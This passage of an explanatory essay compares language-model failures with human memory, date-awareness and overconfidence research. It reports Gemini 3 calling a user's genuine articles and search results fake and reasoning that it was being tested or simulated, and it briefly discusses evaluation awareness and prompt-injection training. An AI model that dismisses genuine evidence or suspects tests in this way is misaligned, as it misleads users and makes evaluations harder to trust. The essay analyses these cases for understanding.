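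The effect appears in people's inferences. Someone who remembers that Luis Enrique coaches PSG may still expect the team to play the way it did under Tuchel. Walters and colleagues found a less subtle failure in qwen3-8b, which sometimes got even the direct question wrong with the current page in its prompt.

A closer counterpart would need two steps. An experimenter could tell a model that Luis Enrique has replaced Tuchel as coach of PSG and check that it gives the new name when asked. The experimenter would then ask which country PSG's coach was born in. If the model answered Germany, where Tuchel comes from, instead of Spain, it would be using the old fact after correctly giving the new one.

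### Old items that block newer ones

George, by contrast, has learned the new name, but the old one interferes when he tries to recall it. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and its effect can be large. Benton Underwood showed in 1957 that people who had learned many word lists in earlier experiments forgot about 75% of a new list within a day, compared with about 25% for people who had learned none.

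Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a similar test for language models. They gave each model a long text that repeatedly assigned new words to 46 categories. "Visual art", for instance, might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to the other categories in between. The model then had to give the latest word for each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

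Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled, and many models ended up near zero. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly outdated words from just before the last update. With more updates, they came from further back, and at the highest levels many were inventions, words that had never appeared in the text. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the amount of text a model could accept had no significant effect.

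Wang and Sun argue that the decline is caused by old words competing with new ones rather than by the length of the text. They kept the text the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked for two categories and right less than 5% of the time when asked for 46. This rules out length as the whole explanation. But the number of old words in each category also stayed the same, so the result may show how hard it is to give 46 answers at once.

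Telling the models to forget earlier updates hardly helped. When the researchers inserted this instruction before the final stretch of updates, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per category, and many errors were now words from just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange before the remaining updates worked better. In it, a user asked for the current words and an assistant gave them, as if that task were finished. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

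According to Wang and Sun, people differ from models in two ways. Beyond a certain point, more old items barely affect people's recall, and people can deliberately disregard old items when told to. Both claims come from earlier psychological experiments. Wang and Sun report no human results on their own task, and nobody could keep 46 categories with hundreds of updates each in mind.

*When Context Changes* (2026) also points out a more basic difference in the conditions. The model still has the whole text, including the latest update, when it answers. The paper uses the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone's 1966 distinction between available information, which memory has retained, and accessible information, which the person can retrieve at that moment. The new coach's name is no longer available to Hannah, while George still has it in memory but can't always access it. The latest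 word is always available in Wang and Sun's test, so the models' failure is closer to George's. But George has to rely on memory, and he could look up the last entry if he had the list in front of him.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested whether the likeness extends to the pattern of errors by comparing proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which newer learning makes older items harder to recall. Proactive interference impaired recall more in all 39 models, whereas researchers typically find the opposite when people learn pairs of words. The timing of the tests may explain some of the difference, because proactive interference in people grows with the delay before recall, and a model that answers immediately after reading a text has no comparable delay. Even so, models and people can make the same kind of mistake while differing in which type of interference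 affects them more.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the failure to attention, the procedure a standard language model uses to combine information from all the earlier text when it computes each new word. The paper argues that attention provides no way to suppress selected entries. This explanation is too strong, because attention can give an entry a weight close to zero, and the success of the made-up exchange shows that models can discount earlier text when they get the right cue. The failure may therefore come partly from training. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* suggests testing this by disabling parts of a model and comparing the model at different stages of training.

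All of these experiments test how models use text supplied with the question. Llama 2 had no such text when it named Tuchel and relied on its weights. Old names might also compete with newer ones in the weights, but a model's results on Wang and Sun's lists are not evidence that they do.

### Later knowledge in answers about the past

Sometimes the right answer is an outdated one. A historian may want to know how Twitter looked to an observer on 1 May 2015, and an investor may want to test a trading strategy using only what people knew at the time. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that leading models mention Elon Musk's later purchase of Twitter and its new name, X, when asked to describe the company as of that date. An earlier test, *ExAnte* (2025), found similar leaks of later information in GPT, Gemini and Claude models under various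 prompts.

Ding and colleagues asked models about events while telling them to answer as of 1, 14 or 30 days beforehand. They counted a leak whenever the model gave the actual outcome:

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

They interpret the higher figures for one day as a sign that models handle dates close to an event poorly. But some outcomes are easy to predict the day before, and the measure counts a good prediction as a leak. This could explain much of the drop for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though it does not explain why Gemini's rate stayed above 40% at 30 days.

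The models also leaked less when instructed to use only information from before a date than when instructed to assume it was that date. They leaked less, too, when the instruction came before the question. Ding and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to criticise answers that used later information. Its average leak rate fell from 76.8% to 0.8%. A rate so close to zero may also mean that the model stopped making predictions that a well-informed person could have made at the time.

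The paper assumes that a person would instinctively set aside what happened later. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias, published in 1975, show that this is often untrue. His participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some groups that one of these outcomes had occurred, and varied which one. Participants who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who were told none, even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it.

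The human error is harder to notice than the models'. Someone describing the Twitter of 2015 would probably not mention X, but might make its later troubles sound more predictable than they were. A model could make both errors. Fischhoff's design would work for models with little change, using an invented war so that the outcome could not come from the training data. Half of the prompts would include an outcome and an instruction to ignore it, and the other half would include neither. If the model rated the outcome as more probable when the prompt included it, the model would show the same bias as Fischhoff's participants, at least in its answers.

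### Comparing the model with the four people

Like Hannah, Llama 2 does not retain corrections. Hannah's amnesia began after she had learned about Tuchel, and explains only why she did not learn about his successors. But Llama 2's training continued until well after Tuchel had left. Its fixed weights explain why it cannot learn from users, but not why it answers with Tuchel rather than Galtier.

Most of the model's errors about changed facts were names that had never been right, so Ian is the best match for many of its other answers. Asking the same question repeatedly can help identify a guess. According to Elbadry and colleagues, a model that gives an outdated name tends to give the same one each time, whereas pure guesses should vary more. Repetition would not reveal that someone like Ian is guessing, because he knows so few coaches that he always picks Tuchel. It therefore helps to ask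 about other clubs as well.

Asking Llama 2 who coached PSG in September 2022 could show whether Fiona or George is the better comparison. If it answered Galtier but still named Tuchel for 2026, it would have learned a newer name and failed to use it, as George does. If it could not name Galtier in reply to any question, it would be more like Fiona, because its usable knowledge of the club would have ended before its training data did.

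## Knowing what year it is, and refusing evidence about it

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had tried the model a day earlier and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. It kept giving the year as 2024, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). Karpathy wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", in a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. When he showed it articles and images, it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It cited supposed giveaways in genuine Wikipedia entries and tiny details in thumbnails from Google Image Search.

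Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model ran a search and agreed with him about the year. He guessed that he had received an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the prompt may have given the wrong date or no date.

Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a summary. After the release, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, read these summaries when she asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The reasoning treated the date in the system prompt, 18 November 2025, as the future, GPT-5 as a model that might not exist and her newsletter as fiction. The date was correct, so an outdated prompt cannot explain these errors. The edits Gemini returned showed no sign of them. Another user, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, saw similar doubts in a substantial fraction of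 conversations, sometimes about the results of web searches.

The problem predates Gemini 3. In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). Gemini 2.5 had attributed 2025 dates in the user's files to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

In February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro still reasoned this way. When one user asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated news items from 2026, which mentioned Donald Trump's second term and Vice President JD Vance, as possible satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it called genuine search results simulated and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it. When asked about the most surprising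 events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the clock was wrong or the user wanted a forecast.

These are anecdotes that users chose to share, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. They do show that a model can have the right date in its prompt and give a good answer, yet still produce reasoning that treats the date as false.

### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

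A model may encode more than one current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured two of them in open models.

The first test uses verb tense. For every year from 1950 to 2050, the researchers gave a model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. English speakers continue with "was" or "were" for a past year and with "is", "are" or "will" for a present or future one, so the researchers added up the probabilities for each group. The associative current year is the first year for which the present and future words together are more probable than the past ones. If "In 2022 there" leads mostly to "was" and "In 2023 there" mostly to "will", the associative current year is 2023.

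They ran this test on 13 base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. The associative year matched the year of the pre-training cutoff in four models, was off by one year in seven models, and was off by two years in the other two. The average error was 0.85 years. In eight of the nine models with an error, the associative year was too early.

The researchers also used Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method, which had an average error of 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair because that method estimates an effective cutoff, not the date of the newest training data.

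The associative year seems to come from the pre-training text. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is pre-trained in two stages, and the data for both are public. The associative year of the 1-billion-weight version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The researchers also counted how often each tense directly followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two datasets. The counts alone gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, so the year moved later in both the model and its training text.

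Facts were a much worse guide to the model's current year than grammar. When the prompt named a dated event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo2 favoured the past tense even for events in its future. The researchers also asked for the latest holder of each of 18 changing titles, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. OLMo2's base versions gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an older answer for 81%. A model that switches tense at 2023 may therefore still name an Olympic host from years before.

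In the second test, a model states the year directly, and its declarative current year is the average of its answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models don't reliably answer questions, so they received unfinished sentences instead. After pre-training, the 1-billion-weight OLMo2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, it gave 2023 every time, and the average probability it assigned to its answer rose from 6% to 60%.

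To find out what fine-tuning had contributed, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it with altered dialogues. In one version they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, and therefore every year. This model still settled on a single year, but it was 2021. In eight other versions they shifted all the years in the dialogues by a fixed amount, between 35 years back and 200 years forward. Seven of these models named exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was one year off. Training the model to answer questions makes its answer consistent, and the years in the dialogues largely determine which year it gives.

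### What a date in the prompt changes

Companies usually tell a chatbot the date in its system prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo2 with a prompt that gave the current year, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model named the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only six (1.7%). Those six matches don't show that the prompt worked, because the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030 and was bound to match a few of the targets.

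They gave the same kind of prompt to ten other models. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights:

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
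| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models did not do consistently better. The paper's general claim is that prompting easily changes the declarative year, which shows in a model's answers, but not the associative year, which shows in its grammar. Two models were exceptions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B matched the prompt more often in their grammar than in their answers, one slightly and the other considerably. The scoring was also strict enough that a model failed if it changed tense in 2041 when the prompt said 2040, so a model with a low score may have had many near misses. All the models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the result may not apply to Gemini 3.

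Other methods did not move both years together either. Fine-tuning on dialogues with shifted years brought the associative year within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but left it near 2020 for most of the more distant targets. Editing the weights moved whichever of the two years the researchers targeted. An edit to the links between years and tenses brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets, but the model still said that it was 2022 or 2023.

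The likely reason is that the two years depend on different computations. For the grammar test, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo2 7B's internal numbers that carried the effect. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the tense changed accordingly. They found no such place for the declarative year, and the layers and words that mattered varied with the form of the question.

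A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a model's output will fit that year.

### Slips, amnesia and long absences

People also get the date wrong for different reasons, and can be told apart by how they respond to a correction.

Many people write last year's date in the first weeks of January. In 1981, the psychologist Donald Norman described this type of mistake as a capture error, in which a habit takes over from a less familiar action that begins the same way. James Reason argued in *Human Error* (1990) that such slips happen when someone's attention is elsewhere at the point where the habit and the intended action diverge. The person knows the new year throughout and will correct the date on rereading it.

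The split in OLMo2 looks similar. Its associative year reflects a vast number of repetitions in old text, and its declarative year can be right at the same time. But people slip only occasionally, and by February they have practised the new date enough for the old one to fade. OLMo2's associative year hardly ever followed the prompt, and the model gets no practice from use because its weights stay fixed. There is also no sign of distraction. The error would be more like a slip if the model got the tense right whenever it was first prompted to compare the two years, which would be easy to test.

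Temporal disorientation lasts longer in memory disorders. In "The Lost Mariner", a chapter of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes Jimmie G., a former sailor with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by heavy drinking. In 1975 Jimmie was 49 but said he was 19 and the year was 1945. Sacks showed him a photograph of the Earth taken from the Moon, and Jimmie said he must be joking, since somebody would have had to take a camera up there. When Sacks gave him a mirror, Jimmie saw his grey hair and panicked, but a few minutes later he had forgotten it.

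Jimmie's remark about the camera is close to what Gemini told Karpathy, and was a sensible inference for someone who thought it was 1945. The main difference is that Jimmie forgot the evidence within minutes, whereas everything Karpathy supplied remained in the conversation for Gemini to use. At the start of the next conversation, without Karpathy's documents, Gemini would be more like Jimmie.

The neurologist Armin Schnider studied patients who act on memories that no longer apply. One of them, a woman of 58, insisted on leaving the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Schnider showed such patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any they had already seen in that series. Later he ran the test again with the same pictures. This time the patients wrongly picked out many pictures they had seen only in the first run. He concluded that they had lost a process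 he calls reality filtering, which checks whether a memory belongs to the present before the person acts on it.

A model that names an official from 2019 as the current one makes a comparable mistake by treating old information as current. In its reasoning, Gemini made the reverse mistake by treating current news as unreal. Calling both failures of reality filtering would be misleading, because Schnider's patients were not generally suspicious of what was in front of them.

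Like the sailor without news, someone who returns from a winter at an Antarctic station has missed recent events. But she knows roughly how long she was away, so if a newspaper mentions an unfamiliar prime minister, she'll assume there was an election. A model with the same gap could react very differently if it doesn't allow for the time since its training.

### "2027 is not next year"

A model can state the date correctly and still get a question about it wrong. In January 2026, Futurism (2026) asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was not, gave the date as 15 January 2026, and said next year would therefore be 2027. It then corrected the contradiction. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, also began with "No" and then reversed its answer.

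Both models stated the right year, so ignorance of the date cannot be the cause. The order of the words may matter more, because both models wrote "No" before they wrote the current year. In text from before 2026, "no" was always the right answer to this question, so the weights may have favoured it. The date from the system prompt may only have had an effect once the model had written it down. The mistake would then be rather like a capture slip, including the quick correction.

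Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did worse. It said that 2027 was two years away from "the current year (2026)", so next year was 2028 and 2027 came after that. "Two years away" would have been right in 2025, so the answer may have used both 2025 and 2026 as the current year. But putting 2027 after 2028 is wrong in any year, so part of the answer is bad arithmetic.

The "No" could also arise because people seldom ask whether something obvious is true, so a model might lean towards "no" for any question of this form. Asking "Is 2026 next year?" in January 2026 would distinguish these explanations. A model that answers as if it were still 2025 should say yes, while one that merely leans towards "no" should correctly say no. An experimenter could also make the model write the date before it answers. If that removed the error, it would support the explanation based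 on word order.

Futurism found that Gemini 3, the model best known for disputing the date, answered the question correctly, while two of its rivals did not. Each chatbot had only one attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how often each would fail.

### Stubbornness or a bad starting estimate

Gemini's refusal to accept evidence resembles what psychologists call belief perseverance. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated it in 1975 by asking participants to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, then revealed that they had fixed these scores in advance. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores did.

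This is an error by any standard, because an invented score is not evidence of ability. Once the participants knew the score was invented, their estimates should have returned to where they started. Gemini's situation was different because nobody had shown that the text it learned from was false. Karpathy was offering new evidence against a conclusion that had some support, and it can be reasonable to hold on to such a conclusion for a while.

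Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far evidence should move an estimate:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 50, or about 2%, that a claimed later date is real. It then reads a news article that is ten times more likely to exist if the date is real than if someone is playing a trick. The odds become 10 to 50, or about 17%. The model would be following the rule if it still said the article was probably fake.

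More articles should help, but only if they are independent. Two further articles that were each ten times likelier on the true date would take the odds to 2 to 1 and then 20 to 1, or 95%. But someone who would forge one article would probably forge six, so five more articles might each be only 1.2 times likelier on the true date. Together they would raise the probability from 17% to about 33%. Search results are harder for a user to fake. If they were 100 times likelier on the true date, they alone would raise the probability from 17% to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Karpathy's account, in which many documents failed and one search succeeded.

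A model can also become more suspicious after reading search results even if it updates correctly. Blair reports that Gemini sometimes searched to find out whether it was in a simulation and became surer that it was. Suppose a model assigns 90% to "it is 2024 and this is an ordinary conversation", 8% to "this is a simulation" and 2% to "it is 2026". It then finds news from 2026, which rules out the first possibility and is equally likely under the other two. Those two stay in the ratio 8 to 2, so the probability of a simulation rises to 80% and that of the true date, 2026, to only 20%.

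People have behaved like this too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, hid on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he did not accept that the Second World War had ended. He knew the date to within days. Search parties left him newspapers and messages from his family, but he concluded that they were American tricks. He expected the enemy to deceive him, so he could dismiss almost anything he found in the same way. He gave up when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty.

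Other details of Karpathy's account are harder to reconcile with sound updating. A model that starts from a bad estimate may conclude that a Wikipedia entry is probably forged, but it should not then find "dead giveaways" in a genuine entry and treat them as independent proof. Lord, Ross and Lepper found a similar pattern in people in 1979, when supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and each side found more faults in the one that contradicted its view. An experimenter could test a model for this by changing only the dates on genuine articles, so that half fall before the model's cutoff and half after it. If the model reported giveaways mainly in the articles with later dates, the dates would be causing the objections.

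The experimenter could also ask for a probability after each new piece of evidence. A model that updates correctly would go from 2% to 17% even while rejecting the first article, whereas one that ignores the evidence would stay at 2%. Karpathy's account gives no such figures, so his case is compatible with either, and the bad starting estimate is the clearer fault. A model is always used after its training data end, so even before it sees any evidence, it should put the probability that some time has passed close to 100%.

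### Why a model might expect a trick

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 too much on tests. Many post-training tasks use invented documents and dates, so a model that treats its input as artificial will often be right during training. It may also score better, which would give the developer little reason to remove the habit. As support, Blair reports that during casual coding tasks, which involved no dates or searches, Gemini's estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%. Such a wide range suggests that the estimates are not very meaningful, and she gives no comparison with other models.

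Even if a model is right that someone is testing it, it should not infer that the date is false. Developers test models after collecting the training data, so most tests also take place after the cutoff.

Another possible cause is training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents, hoping that a model will obey them. Developers train models to distrust such text, and the distrust might spread to surprising news. However, Gemini also doubted the date in its system prompt, which comes from the product's operator and not from a web page. To explain that, the distrust would have to have spread far beyond such text.

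The explanation could also be simpler. Any document written before the cutoff and set in November 2025 was a forecast, a plan or a story. A model that learned from such documents may continue a text with that date as if it were fiction, which is how Gemini treated Blair's newsletter. The kind of character that post-training has taught the model to play may also matter.

An experimenter could help choose between these explanations by giving the same task a date before the cutoff. The doubts should vanish if old text is responsible, but some should remain if training on tests is.

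### Instructions about the date and about searching

Anthropic uses a comparison with people to deal with this problem. In its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, it told the model to answer like a well-informed person from January 2026, the model's cutoff month. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) keeps that instruction, as does *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), with June 2026 as the cutoff month.

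The comparison does not settle how the model should react to news from after its cutoff. A well-informed person from January who met someone from November might suspect a joke. Both prompts therefore add a rule that Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff unless it can check them by searching. A model that followed this rule would not have told Karpathy that his articles were fake. The prompt for Fable 5.1 also says that Claude should admit when it has no real basis for a name or figure instead of guessing.

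Anthropic gives Claude news of some events in its prompts. In one prompt, it tells Claude that US export controls had led to a suspension of access, which ended on 1 July 2026. It adds that these events came after Claude's training data and that Claude knows of them only from this notice, and it instructs Claude not to deny that the suspension happened.

The published prompts mostly tell Claude to refer people to web search, because Anthropic publishes only the versions for chats in which search is off. Outsiders therefore cannot see how the company tells Claude to treat search results that contradict its training. The November prompt for Opus 4.7, however, requires Claude to look for a suitable tool before saying that it lacks real-time data, and to give a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine only after looking up the label.

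None of these prompts tells the model how much time to assume has passed if it has no date, as can happen when programmers call a model directly. Published dates allow a rough estimate. The release dates below are those of the first prompts that Anthropic published for each model:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | First prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Start of August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 6.5 months |
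| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | End of June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |

Claude Opus 5 fits the same range. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives its cutoff as May 2026, and Anthropic was offering it by 1 September, so its gap was at most four months. Other companies' gaps can be longer. The version of ChatGPT that denied the raid on Caracas in January 2026 was answering 15 months after its cutoff.

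People also keep using a model long after its release. Opus 4.7 was still available in November 2026, more than nine months after its cutoff. If the average gap at release is about four months, and people use a model evenly over the following year, the average time since the cutoff is about ten months. The gap may be somewhat longer when measured from a model's own estimate of its cutoff, because these estimates tend to be too early. *LLMLagBench* found this in some models' stated cutoffs, and van Adrichem and colleagues found it in the grammar of eight of their 13 models.

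This gives a much better starting estimate than odds of 1 to 50. If cutoffs fall evenly across the calendar, a date ten months after the cutoff is in the following year ten times out of twelve, so the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the later year. The same article that raised the probability from 2% to 17% would now raise it from 83% to 98%.

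## Sounding sure and being sure

Gemini told Andrej Karpathy, without hedging, that his news articles were fakes. The wording does not show how probable the model's computations made that claim, or what figure Gemini would have given if asked how sure it was. People who call a chatbot overconfident may mean any of several things, only some of which have a counterpart in human psychology.

### Four kinds of confidence

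Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The right answer is Canberra. "Confidence" could refer to four different features of this reply, shown here with invented numbers:

| Kind | How to measure it | In this example | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | Ask readers how sure the reply sounds | Very sure | Tone and choice of words |
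| Answer probability | Record the probability the model assigned to each possible answer | Sydney 55%, Canberra 40% | None that an experimenter can read off |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | 90% | A person's reply to the same question |
| Answering or abstaining | Count how often the model says it doesn't know | It answered | Leaving an exam question blank |

Answer probability is the hardest of these to interpret. A model may split its probability between "Sydney" and "the city of Sydney", although they are the same answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared answer probability with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and found that answer probabilities tended to be higher and slightly less accurate. But the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written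 that the answer should be C, "C" is almost certain to come next, so its probability mainly measures whether the model will repeat itself.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats the confidence a model states as the true test of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. An outside observer can also infer uncertainty from answer probabilities, but this involves no report from the model.

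*Abstention geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that Llama 3.1 8B's internal numbers carried information about whether a question had an answer. This information was separate from the model's tendency to abstain from answering.

Researchers usually judge stated confidence by its calibration, which is how closely it matches the actual rate of being right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for 60 answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right, then gives 60% confidence for 40 answers and gets 28 (70%) right. It is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 76%, so the averages make it look almost perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error avoids this by averaging the size of the gap in each group, which is 10 percentage points here.

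Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had assigned 76% confidence to every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used those figures to decide which answers to check.

### Overconfidence in people

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" loosely too. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divided the research into three kinds:

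- Overestimation: a student thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three.
- Overplacement: a student thinks she came top of the class when half the class did better.
- Overprecision: someone is too certain of a belief. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile or some other quantity, the range contains the right figure less than half the time.

An experimenter can test a model for overestimation by asking it to predict its score, and for overprecision by asking it for ranges. Overplacement is harder to test, because "above average" in a model's answer could mean compared with people, other chatbots or the model's own predecessors. The test only makes sense if the experimenter names the group and knows how its members scored.

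Most studies ask for a confidence percentage after each answer, which mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia both overrates their performance on that question and holds a belief too firmly. Moore and Healy found that about 74% of studies of overestimation in people used this method, so the human and model results often have the same ambiguity.

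The other measures don't fit any of the three kinds. A person can sound certain out of habit, and whether someone leaves an exam question blank depends on the penalty for a wrong answer as well as on how sure they are. Answer probability has no human equivalent, so a model's answer probabilities and people's stated percentages measure different things.

### Harder questions and larger gaps

Stated confidence allows the most direct comparison between models and people. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect.

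The researchers wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real probability from official American life tables. For 1 year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The stated probability therefore rose by 46 points from the 1-year range to the 20-year range, while the real probability rose by 82.

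The study had no human participants, so the likeness is to earlier research on people. It is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because Moore and Healy's theory predicts the same pattern for almost anyone with imperfect information. On their account, a person who has just taken a quiz combines the score they expected beforehand with a rough sense of how it went:

estimated score = α × expected score + (1 − α) × sense of how it went

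The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when that sense is less reliable. Suppose someone expects 5 out of 10 and α is 0.4. If the quiz is easy and they get 9, their estimate will average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4, which is too low. If it is hard and they get 1, their estimate will average 2.6, which is too high. The formula follows from Bayes' rule and would apply to a person, a language model or a weather forecaster. The hard-easy effect could therefore be a case of convergence, in the biological sense used earlier.

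The size of the effect also varied greatly. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, had an average stated confidence of 53.5%, and the real probability that their answers were right averaged 54.2%. For the six ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the question. Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed property of language models, although some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from recalling the life tables and doing the arithmetic.

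*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that when models were prompted to answer as an expert or a layperson, their stated confidence changed to suit the stereotype while their accuracy stayed the same. In this respect, stated confidence does not track accuracy, and a model may partly be predicting what such a character would say. Asking for the confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced overconfidence and made stated confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

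### Estimates before and after a task

People usually know more about how they did on a test after taking it than before. To find out whether chatbots do too, Trent Cash and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and chatbots the same tasks. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a poster, reports the first task, which was to predict the results of American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated. Google's Bard was overconfident by 0.71 standard deviations, a result of borderline statistical significance, and people were underconfident by 0.10. People and chatbots were all bad at telling which of their own predictions would be right, scoring from 0.05 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means that confidence has no relation to being right and 1 means a perfect relation.

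The full paper appeared in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025 and added tasks such as predicting the Academy Awards, answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and chatbots had fairly similar success rates, and both tended to overestimate how well they would do. Only the people appeared able to adjust their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of a person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. This fits Moore and Healy's formula with α at one third, since 18/3 + 15 × 2/3 = 16.

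Gemini's results on the drawings do not fit the formula. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. If it had no information about how the task went, α would be 1 and the estimate would stay at about 10, which is the highest estimate the formula allows when α is between 0 and 1.

One possible explanation is that people remember the effort. Someone who stared blankly at most of the drawings knows that the game went badly. Gemini had only the 20 fluent answers in its conversation, and in ordinary text fluent answers usually come from someone who did well. An experimenter could test this by showing the model another system's 20 answers and asking how many were right. If its estimate was again about 14, it would be judging its own answers the same way it judges another system's.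 The chatbots in these studies are also old, and Michael and colleagues' results with reasoning models suggest that newer ones might do better.

### What readers hear in the wording

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so they judge a chatbot's confidence mostly by how it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much this misleads people. They showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the probabilities the model itself assigned to the answers.

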